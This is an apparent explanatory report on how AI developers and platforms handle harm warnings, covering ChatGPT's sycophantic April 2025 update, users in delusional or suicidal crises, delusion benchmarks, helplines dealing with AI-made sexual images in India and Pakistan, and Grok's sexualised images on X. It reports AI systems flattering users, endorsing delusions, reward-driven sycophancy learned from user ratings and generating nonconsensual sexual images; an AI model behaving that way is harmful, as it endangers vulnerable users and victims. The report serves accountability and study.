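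The handling times need even more care because OpenAI's figure for each broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. Suppose a category had three subcategories, one with 900 notices and a median of 300 hours, and two with five notices each and a median of two hours. OpenAI would report two hours for the whole category, although at least 450 of the 910 notices had taken more than 12 days. The subcategory medians, read alongside the number of notices in each, give a better indication of how long people wait.

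The letter describes these figures as the median time "to take action" but doesn't explain how reports that were closed without action or never reviewed affect them. Meta's response times left a similar gap. In 2025, OpenAI received no orders under the DSA from EU governments to act against illegal content or hand over information.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, and only the parts of Claude's website and app that Anthropic considers subject to the Act. OpenAI, by contrast, reports on its whole chat function, so comparing the two companies' totals would be misleading. Anthropic also remarks that the EU's templates do not always suit a service like Claude. This is a fair point, because the templates have places for removed content and suspended accounts, but the best response to a bad answer may be a change to the model.

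Outside the EU reports, both companies publish much more about their users' conduct than about complaints against their products. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. In the same period, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Neither page states how many people wrote in about a harmful answer or how many of them got a reply.

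From January 2027, when the DSA's strictest rules begin to apply to ChatGPT, researchers approved under the Act can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its measures against them are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Data on how OpenAI handles individual reports isn't public, so a group like CCDH would probably need an approved researcher to obtain it. The group would also have to persuade OpenAI or a regulator that slow replies to reports about suicide bear on a systemic risk, which does not seem difficult.

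### What OpenAI offers its own staff

OpenAI can run a procedure with named steps and deadlines, because it already has one for employees. Under its policy on raising concerns, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), an employee who reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, should get an acknowledgement within two business days. A team without a conflict of interest then investigates, and the employee should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may check in with the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

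These deadlines do not apply to what OpenAI calls AI safety concerns, which include "unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm". The nurse's complaint would count as one if an employee raised it. OpenAI expects staff to discuss these concerns with colleagues first. If that does not work, or they would rather not, they can go to the compliance team, anonymously if they wish. The team reviews the concern with experts and can pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.

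This process checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the compliance team may conclude that they already are. OpenAI says explicitly that it is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous has no guaranteed date for an answer, and the policy warns that not everyone will be satisfied. OpenAI has reasons for this, since disagreements about model safety can be technical and have no clear culprit. But its firmest deadlines apply to reports of a colleague's misconduct rather than of a dangerous product.

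Even so, the policy gives employees more than the nurse would get: a team that tracks each concern, a route to the board, protection from retaliation and a message when the review is over. It also covers contractors and other members of what OpenAI calls its extended workforce. In the EU, where the law requires it, the protections extend to suppliers, volunteers and former employees. The policy does not cover a helpline that only uses ChatGPT or hears from people who do.

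The two systems could connect at one point, if someone at OpenAI opened the nurse's report, believed her, could not get colleagues to act and then raised it as a safety concern. Her warning might then reach the board's safety committee. The compliance team would tell the employee when it had finished, but the policy does not require anyone to tell the nurse.

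## ChatGPT and users in crisis in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a surge of puzzling emails. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into them, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

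These messages reached the top of the company, unlike the 20 reports that CCDH sent through the web form that autumn. But the senders were thrilled with the product, so their emails didn't look like harm warnings, and someone had to recognise the enthusiasm as a possible symptom. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report what the lieutenants found or whether anyone wrote back.

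Other warnings went to a regulator and a journalist. That same month, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" involving ChatGPT, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* recounts that some users in distress wrote to Kashmir Hill because ChatGPT had recommended her as an "empathetic" journalist. The Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

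OpenAI could have searched its own records for more cases, but its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not psychological distress. The company had known of the risk for years. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen. In 2020 she tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

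### The study of heavy users

OpenAI had also just finished a study with the MIT Media Lab of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional lives. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness and dependence, without anyone reading the text (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). They also collected 4,076 survey responses and ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people.

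The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and socialised less. This is a correlation, so lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and the researchers warned against looking only at figures for the whole platform.

After a study, OpenAI's safety researchers had the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea went no further until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

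The colleagues were right that the trial was too small to reveal the most serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 would contain 0.7 such people on average, and about half of such groups would contain none. The trial also didn't measure delusions. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so it needed much less evidence than withdrawing a model would. OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of its heaviest users and compared the results.

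### Why OpenAI released the April update

In April OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the developer's reward signals score the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. According to OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

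The company's checks before release pointed in different directions.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus some questions about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions, according to the Times |
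| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations, known as "vibe checks" | Some found that the model "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked it |

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one that did in 2022. OpenAI released this version because its test results were good, despite what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and later said this was "the wrong call". Four employees told the Times that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to this version every day.

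But the A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings as evidence that the result was good, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on the test. Only the testers were in a position to notice that users were approving of flattery.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned the company. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but didn't record it as a test result. Either way, OpenAI had no rule that allowed such a concern to stop a launch.

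### Three days to withdraw it

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained in public about the model's absurd praise, and it encouraged one user's mock business idea, a "soggy cereal cafe". By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

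OpenAI addressed the April complaints about ChatGPT's irritating flattery within days, while the March emails led to no known change for months. This was partly because OpenAI had an older version ready to restore, whereas the emails described a pattern with no obvious fix. The April complaints were also numerous, public and easy to check, since anyone could ask ChatGPT about a silly business idea and see the flattery.

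For people in long, delusional conversations, the rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery. OpenAI's first, shorter postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as having "more balanced" responses. But that version dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

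In the detailed postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some versions early
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

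The first promise directly addresses what went wrong in April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the lack of sycophancy testing also fell short of OpenAI's earlier public commitments to "rigorous measurement". But none of the promised changes would have helped with the March emails, because they concern what OpenAI does before a launch. The only new outside input would come from users who volunteer to try a model, and someone whose brother has stopped sleeping because of ChatGPT is unlikely to be among them.

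### Clinicians, new figures and lawsuits

In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Afterwards, employees told him about the difficult experiences of friends and relatives. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions.

That month the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line to him but had also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In early September it said it was starting to send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models and that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard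 ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how many users might be in crisis. It estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap between the groups.

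These numbers show that OpenAI could measure the problem the emails described. It had run classifiers over millions of conversations in late 2024, so it could probably have built one for delusions in March and had a rough count by summer. The numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of these users would have been ill or suicidal without it. OpenAI also cautioned that small differences in method could change the estimates a great deal.

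More than 170 clinicians helped with the October changes by writing ideal answers, rating ChatGPT's responses and advising on how to analyse them. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. In OpenAI's automated test of difficult conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, 92 percent of the updated model's answers were acceptable, up from 27 percent for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had written both the rules and the test. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

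The advisers improved the way ChatGPT answers people in distress, but OpenAI did not describe them as a way for hospitals or helplines to report new kinds of cases. The pressure to increase use also remained. In the same month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by year's end.

Two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included delusions, dependency and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". One of the two legal groups, Tech Justice Law, filed three more suits on 16 October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Courts have yet to test most of these claims, but a lawsuit, unlike an email to the chief executive, obliges a company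 to respond.

### What independent tests found in 2026

Researchers have since turned some of the personal accounts into evidence that a developer can check. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Everyone in the sample reported harm, so the study can't show how common such conversations are.

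Several of the same researchers then built a test from 18 users' conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models the real conversation up to a certain point and scored the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3 percent of replies, compared with 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Replies were worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

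In October 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models stayed over 95 percent reliable in long conversations. This conflicts less with the *DelusionEval* result than it seems to, because OpenAI's published example involved users asking for self-harm instructions, which a model can handle by refusing, whereas *DelusionEval* checked whether the model actively discouraged the user.

A model can also detect a crisis without doing enough about it. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from an invented user sliding into psychosis. GPT-4o began to treat the conversation as a clinical matter on day 22, and GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7. But neither of the two GPT-5.1 versions tested ever advised the user to step away from the chatbot, advice close to what OpenAI's researchers had wanted from the break reminder.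 Three Claude models from the same period gave that advice on most days. Each model went through the script only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Most researchers test models through the interface for software developers, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) also tested them on the ordinary ChatGPT website. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply. Through the developer interface, GPT-5 showed mostly harmful behaviour in August 2025 and mostly helpful behaviour in October, although the model's name had not changed.

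Other tests also favour the newer models. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of up to 116 turns and found GPT-4o among the riskiest and GPT-5.2 among the safer ones, 404 Media reported. A *JAMA Psychiatry* study found that GPT-5 responded better to psychotic prompts than the free version of ChatGPT, though all three versions tested often responded badly. JAMA Network noted that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so to use the free version.

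### Telling a rare harm from noise

Usage data can make a user's crisis look like success. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Times that to a company, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). Someone who talks to ChatGPT for ten hours a day raises the averages that a product team wants to raise. A few dozen strange emails seem negligible beside hundreds of millions of satisfied users.

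That comparison is misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and an update pushes 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000, into a severe crisis. An A/B test with 50,000 users would include half a case on average, and most likely none. The company would need about 300,000 users in the test to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

Now suppose that one in 100 of the people in crisis writes to the company. It would get ten emails, or one for every 10 million users. But the company should compare that with the number of such emails it normally gets. If it usually receives four a week and now receives 14, chance alone would produce that many or more in less than one week in 10,000. The company would need to have counted these emails before the update, which means giving them their own category instead of filing them under "other". It would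 also have to rule out the possibility that a news story had prompted more people to write.

The company can also use the emails to narrow its search for users in crisis. Suppose it has a classifier that flags 90 percent of users in crisis and wrongly flags one in 1,000 others. Staff read the senders' conversations, with their permission, and notice that most had sessions longer than six hours. Only 50,000 users have such sessions, but they include half of the people in crisis.

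| Invented figures | All users | Users with very long sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users | 100,000,000 | 50,000 |
| People in crisis | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 450 |
| False flags | About 100,000 | About 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | Under 1% | About 90% |

Searching everyone's conversations would produce too many false positives to find the real cases easily, a problem OpenAI compared to screening for a rare disease. Searching only long sessions, the pattern described in the emails, would make the task manageable. The real gain would probably be smaller, because long sessions may contain more fiction and role-play that looks like delusion. But even if the classifier made ten times as many mistakes in that group, nearly half of its flags would be correct. The search would miss people who reach a crisis in short sessions, so the company would still need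 to read new emails that don't fit the pattern.

The emails and flags would not prove that the update caused the crises, because any product with 100 million users has some who are psychotic. The company could test this by comparing the rate of crises among users who had received the update with the rate among those who had not yet. That would take time, but in the meantime the company could show a break reminder to people six hours into a conversation and ask a psychiatrist to read the 14 emails.

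## Local helplines and AI-made sexual images

The people who emailed Sam Altman in March 2025 were ChatGPT users and knew whom to write to. A woman whose face appears in an AI-made sexual image often has never used the tool that produced it and doesn't know its name. She may learn that the image exists only when a blackmailer or a relative sends it to her. If she calls a helpline, its staff write to the platform where the image is spreading. In the best-documented cases from India, there is no sign that anyone contacted the tool's developer.

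### What two helplines count

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a Pakistani nonprofit, has run a helpline for people facing online abuse since 2016. The helpline received 3,012 new cases in 2025, down from the 3,171 complaints that the newspaper Dawn reported for 2024. *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report* (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026) lists 672 reports of financial fraud, 600 of hacking and 32 involving generative AI or deepfakes, 30 of which concerned women or trans women.

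The RATI Foundation in Mumbai runs Meri Trustline, a helpline for online sexual abuse, cyberbullying and private pictures shared without consent. People can reach it by phone, WhatsApp or email (RATI Foundation, *Meri Trustline*). In 2025 RATI and Tattle, an Indian technology research group, published *Make it Real*, a study of the helpline's cases. About one in ten involved AI-generated images, and 92 percent of the AI cases targeted women.

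AI accounts for about 1 percent of DRF's cases and 10 percent of RATI's, but much of the gap comes from the kinds of cases each helpline handles. DRF takes many calls about fraud and hacked accounts. Its 32 AI cases equal about 6 percent of its 361 reports of image-based abuse and 150 reports of intimate images shared without consent combined, though this figure is rough because one case can fall under several headings. DRF's category of image-based abuse also includes edited pictures, so it may contain some AI-made images, and 32 is probably a minimum.

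DRF's helpline recorded fewer AI cases in 2025 than in 2024, though DRF cautions that fewer calls need not mean less abuse. Its director, Nighat Dad, warned that AI was "scaling harm at speed", according to The News' *DRF report warns of spike in minors' cases, AI risks*. The helpline's count doesn't support her warning, but DRF's monitoring of public posts fits it better. During the floods of September 2025, for example, DRF found sexualised AI images that presented women as distressed flood victims.

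AI has also changed who can carry out this kind of abuse. In most of RATI's cases involving AI-made sexual content, the victim and the perpetrator had no previous connection. RATI's co-founder Siddharth told reporters that a boyfriend once needed nude pictures of a woman to threaten her, but now anyone can threaten to make one.

A picture doesn't have to be nude to cause harm. Sarwar and colleagues describe people circulating ordinary photographs with suggestive captions, emojis or music to damage a woman's reputation. A developer that tests its image generator only for nudity would miss pictures that can do serious harm in Pakistan.

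### From a loan app to WhatsApp

Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by Tattle and the news outlet Decode, recounts the case of a 31-year-old woman in Assam, in north-eastern India. In April 2025 she downloaded a loan app called ScoreClimb and uploaded her tax card and a photograph, as the app required. Within days, blackmailers were threatening her with AI-made nude images based on the photograph. When she refused to pay, they sent an image to her WhatsApp contacts, and strangers began making explicit calls to her. She tried a cybercrime helpline and then contacted Meri Trustline.

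| Who could have acted | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Cybercrime helpline | She contacted it first, with no reported result |
| Meri Trustline | It took up her case |
| WhatsApp | After an escalation, it confirmed that it had acted |
| ScoreClimb's operators | She never learned who they were |
| Maker of the undressing tool | No reported contact |

The calls stopped. The investigation gives no date for WhatsApp's reply. DESIblitz's summary of *Make it Real* describes what seems to be the same case and reports that WhatsApp removed abusive content only after it had spread. DRF's escalations to WhatsApp in 2025 took an average of 1.5 days. Even if Meri Trustline got an answer that fast, a blackmailer can send a picture to a whole contact list in minutes.

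Helplines can also lose time before they contact a platform. A RATI caseworker has to read policies that run to hundreds of pages to work out which rule a post breaks, and finding the right way to report it can take days, according to Tattle's *Teaching an LLM to Read Platform Policies for Child Safety* (2026). Tattle and RATI are exploring whether a language model could do this search.

A copyright complaint may be the most effective way to get an image removed. *Make it Real* found that these complaints often got content removed when reports of gender-based harm did not. Platforms have a strong reason to act on them because ignoring a valid complaint risks liability under American copyright law. But the copyright usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, so this works better for a selfie than for a studio portrait. Using copyright may also hide the abuse from the platform, whose staff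 could count the case as a copyright dispute.

Platforms sometimes reject valid reports. In Belgaum, in the Indian state of Karnataka, a network of anonymous accounts targeted women and teenage girls who were gaining an audience on Instagram. The accounts inserted AI-made nude images into the victims' own videos, too briefly for automated moderation to catch. When Meri Trustline first reported this, Instagram replied that the content didn't break its rules. As Instagram removed accounts, new ones appeared with slightly different names and the same logo.

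### How long platforms take to answer

DRF's helpline, which has reserved channels, escalated reports to platforms 221 times in 2025, including 133 times to Meta's services. These reports cover every kind of abuse, not only AI-made images.

| Service | Average response, in days | Median response, in days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 6.1 | 3 |
| Facebook | 5.4 | 3 |
| TikTok | 1.6 | 1 |
| WhatsApp | 1.5 | 1.5 |

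Some cases took 28 to 90 days or longer. The medians for Facebook and Instagram are more than three times the 0.87 days that Meta reported for its whole Trusted Partner program in 2024. Meta may have become slower, DRF's cases may be harder than most, or DRF may have included the time it spent contesting refusals.

YouTube answered the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) fairly quickly, in 2.4 days on average, but rejected a high proportion of its reports. Its standard replies didn't explain how it had weighed the local context. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), DRF also complains that platforms repeatedly fail to moderate harm in languages other than English. Meta states in *Combating sextortion and intimate image abuse* that its teams review reports in more than 70 languages. Both claims can be true, because a reviewer who reads Urdu may still miss the danger.

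### Why the warning stops at the platform

The platform where an image is posted is easy to identify, has a reporting form and controls the post. The maker of the AI tool used to create the image is much harder to find. Decode and Tattle spent three months tracing the businesses behind undressing tools, and no helpline could do that for each caller.

In another case from Assam, investigators did learn which tools a man had used, but only after his arrest in July 2025. Police say he spent years running a fake online persona with his former girlfriend's face and sold access to explicit content. He had subscribed to the commercial image services Midjourney, OpenArt and Dzine, though he did not use all of them for explicit pictures. Meta gave police the phone number and internet address data that led to him, but Linktree, which hosted his page of paid links, gave them nothing. By June 2026 prosecutors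 had yet to file charges.

Midjourney and similar services run their models on their own computers, so they can see what a customer made and ban the account. A warning that includes a username could therefore stop further images from that account. The investigation doesn't mention anyone sending the three services such a warning.

Many undressing tools instead use models that anyone can download. A large developer first trains a general model on billions of pictures or videos. Someone else then adapts it using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights (the numbers the model learned) unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adaptation of rank 16 adds 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original count. As few as 20 images or videos can be enough, and the training can run on a personal computer.

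Every video model that Decode and Tattle analysed was adapted from Wan, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Like the developer in the Durban example, Alibaba cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Even if a helpline managed to trace a picture back to Wan and wrote to Alibaba, the company could not stop the person who made the picture.

Hugging Face and CivitAI, the American companies that host many of the adapted models, can at least remove them from their sites. CivitAI told the reporters that it bans content showing real, identifiable people and removes it when found. This rule may not cover a model that animates any photograph a user supplies, because such a model need not contain a real person's likeness when its maker uploads it. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporters.

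A harm warning is useful only if its recipient would rather not cause the harm, and the operators of undressing tools sell that harm as their product, although they are easier to reach in one sense because their bots on the messaging service Telegram reply to anyone. Closing a bot achieves little, because most of the bots in the investigation relied on the same software on a European server, and one offered users a way to clone it.

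Warnings may therefore do more good if they go to the companies that such operators depend on. Michelle Ding, a researcher at Brown University, recommends targeting payment processors, app stores and search engines. Reporters traced two payment addresses in the network to accounts at large Indian banks and passed them to the authorities. Meta also sells advertising to these businesses. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) counted 11,336 such ads on Meta's platforms from February, and Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them. Meta presumably has payment details for the advertisers, so it may be able to identify toolmakers whom a helpline can't.

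xAI's chatbot Grok is an exception, because the same company ran both the image tool and the platform where its pictures spread.

### What an image fingerprint can and can't do

StopNCII, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, helps adults stop an intimate image from spreading. The user selects the picture on her phone or computer, which turns it into a hash, a string of 256 ones and zeros that summarises its visual pattern. The picture never leaves her device. StopNCII shares the hash with participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

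When someone uploads a picture, a company can calculate its hash and count the positions where it differs from the hash on the list. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 positions by chance. The hash of a resized or recompressed copy usually differs from the original's in only a few. If the company treats 31 or fewer differences as a match, it will catch many altered copies and very rarely flag an unrelated picture.

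This works only for an image the victim already has. If the blackmailer makes another from the same loan photograph, with a different pose and background, its hash will probably be nothing like the first one's. She would have to obtain the new image and submit that too. According to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, the charity's helpline for British adults dealt with an average of 10.9 images per woman. The helpline reported 20,841 images for removal, counting both AI-made and other images, and got 94 percent taken down, leaving about 1,250 online.

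A hash would have helped the woman in Assam little on WhatsApp, because WhatsApp encrypts private messages and cannot compare the pictures in them with a list. It could have stopped copies on Facebook or Instagram. For children, Meri Trustline has a separate arrangement with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse images. A counsellor sends the child a link to a single-use page where the child can submit pictures and web addresses to the foundation's analysts, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Meri Trustline*.

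StopNCII's hashes identify abusive images, so they would not match the ordinary portrait that someone uploads to an undressing service. The service could in theory refuse to process any photograph on a list, but a woman would have to submit every photograph of herself that a stranger might find, and services that profit from these images would have no reason to check the list.

### Proving that an image is fake

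Another problem is persuading people that a picture or recording isn't real, and forensic analysis can help. In March 2023, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The force connects journalists, fact-checkers and rights defenders with forensic experts who examine suspect material. WITNESS also set up a Brazilian version for the October 2026 elections, according to its *Reality Check*.

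Some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give a reliable result in 36 percent of the cases WITNESS analysed. The causes included heavy compression and a lack of suitable training data. Compression is likely to be a problem for pictures that people forward repeatedly on messaging apps.

Even a reliable result may not help a victim much. The woman in Assam told counsellors that she felt deeply shamed even though people might have suspected the image was fake. Proof could matter more to a police officer or a court. But showing that AI made a picture doesn't identify the tool, and a helpline would need to know which tool was used to warn its maker.

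### What the helplines ask for

DRF addresses its recommendations to police, lawmakers and social media platforms, and none to companies that build image generators. It wants platforms to treat reports from trusted local groups as urgent, keep escalation channels open when they reorganise, publish response times by country and improve automated moderation in regional languages. DESIblitz reports that RATI urges technology companies to share data that could help track and remove abusive images.

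Governments have also concentrated on platforms. Since February 2026, Indian rules have required platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within two hours of a complaint, and the US Take It Down Act also sets a deadline. The Integrity Institute's *Public Comment on Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026) argues that the burden "necessarily falls on distribution platforms" because not all AI systems will block such images. This is realistic for tools built on downloadable models, but it is a weaker reason to exempt companies that run their own generators and can close an abuser's account.

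DRF's report mentions no formal arrangement with an AI developer, and RATI describes working with social media platforms, police and other protection services. Under a simple agreement with a commercial image service, a helpline could send the picture, with the victim's consent, and the service would search its records for the account that made it. If the service found the account, it could close it, preserve the evidence for police and tell the helpline what it had done. Otherwise, the helpline could at least rule out that service.

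## Grok's sexualised images

Sexualised images made with Grok spread across the social network X in January 2026. No helpline had to trace the tool that made them. Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns both Grok and X, could change the model, delete the posts and suspend the users who requested the images. Fifteen American advocacy groups had described the danger almost five months earlier in a letter to prosecutors and regulators.

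### The letter of August 2025

xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, on 4 August 2025. Users who turned a generated picture into a video could choose from four options, one of them called "spicy". The next day Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, reported getting topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on a first attempt, without asking for nudity. On 7 August xAI made the generator free for everyone.

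The groups tested Grok Imagine on 11 August, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). They found that xAI offered the "spicy" option for pictures the generator had made, which could look like a specific real person, but not for real photographs that users uploaded. The age check on phones asked for a year of birth, with 2000 already filled in.

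The groups wrote that xAI could remove the limit on uploaded photographs at any moment, and that this small choice "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They expected xAI to remove it because, in their view, X and Musk had a habit of removing safeguards in the name of free speech.

According to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call for Enforcement Against xAI*, the letter, dated 14 August, went to the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, the 93 US Attorneys' Offices and the Federal Trade Commission. The letter, which was not addressed to xAI, asked the recipients to investigate possible breaches of the laws on intimate images, deceptive business practices and children's privacy.

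It is unclear whether any group also warned xAI directly. UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations*, from January 2026, says that civil society groups had been raising the alarm about Grok since its launch, which could mean messages to the company or only public statements. Groups had some reason to doubt that writing to xAI would help. Musk had sued CCDH over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent. SpaceDaily reports that when the news agency AFP emailed xAI for comment in January, it got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

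### What changed at the end of December

Grok also has a public account on X, where the limit that the groups had found in Grok Imagine did not protect people. A user can reply to someone else's post, mention Grok and ask it to change the photograph, and the account posts the altered picture in the same thread. By May 2025, users had got it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie.

Requests for sexualised images became widespread in late December. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes this to a new feature for altering pictures. On 31 December Musk also shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images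 from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Because the new feature and Musk's posts came so close together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to this fourteenfold rise.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, describes how some of the youngest targets became targets. Teenagers, most of them girls, posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for harmless pictures, such as one of themselves as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests, and Grok carried them out.

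On 5 January the Consumer Federation of America wrote to the authorities again. In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, Winters (2026) wrote that in August the feature had been in a separate app, with some obstacles to using real photographs. Now anyone could have Grok undress a person in an image on command, in a public feed. Winters, who runs the federation's work on AI and privacy, rejected the idea that the AI had "gone rogue" and blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI. He asked the offices to open investigations "immediately and publicly", so he evidently knew of none since the first letter.

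### How many images

Besides the counts by the Times and Bouchaud, two others indicate the scale. CCDH published an estimate on 22 January, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

| Count | Period | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | A Google model described 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
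| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and staff checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% |
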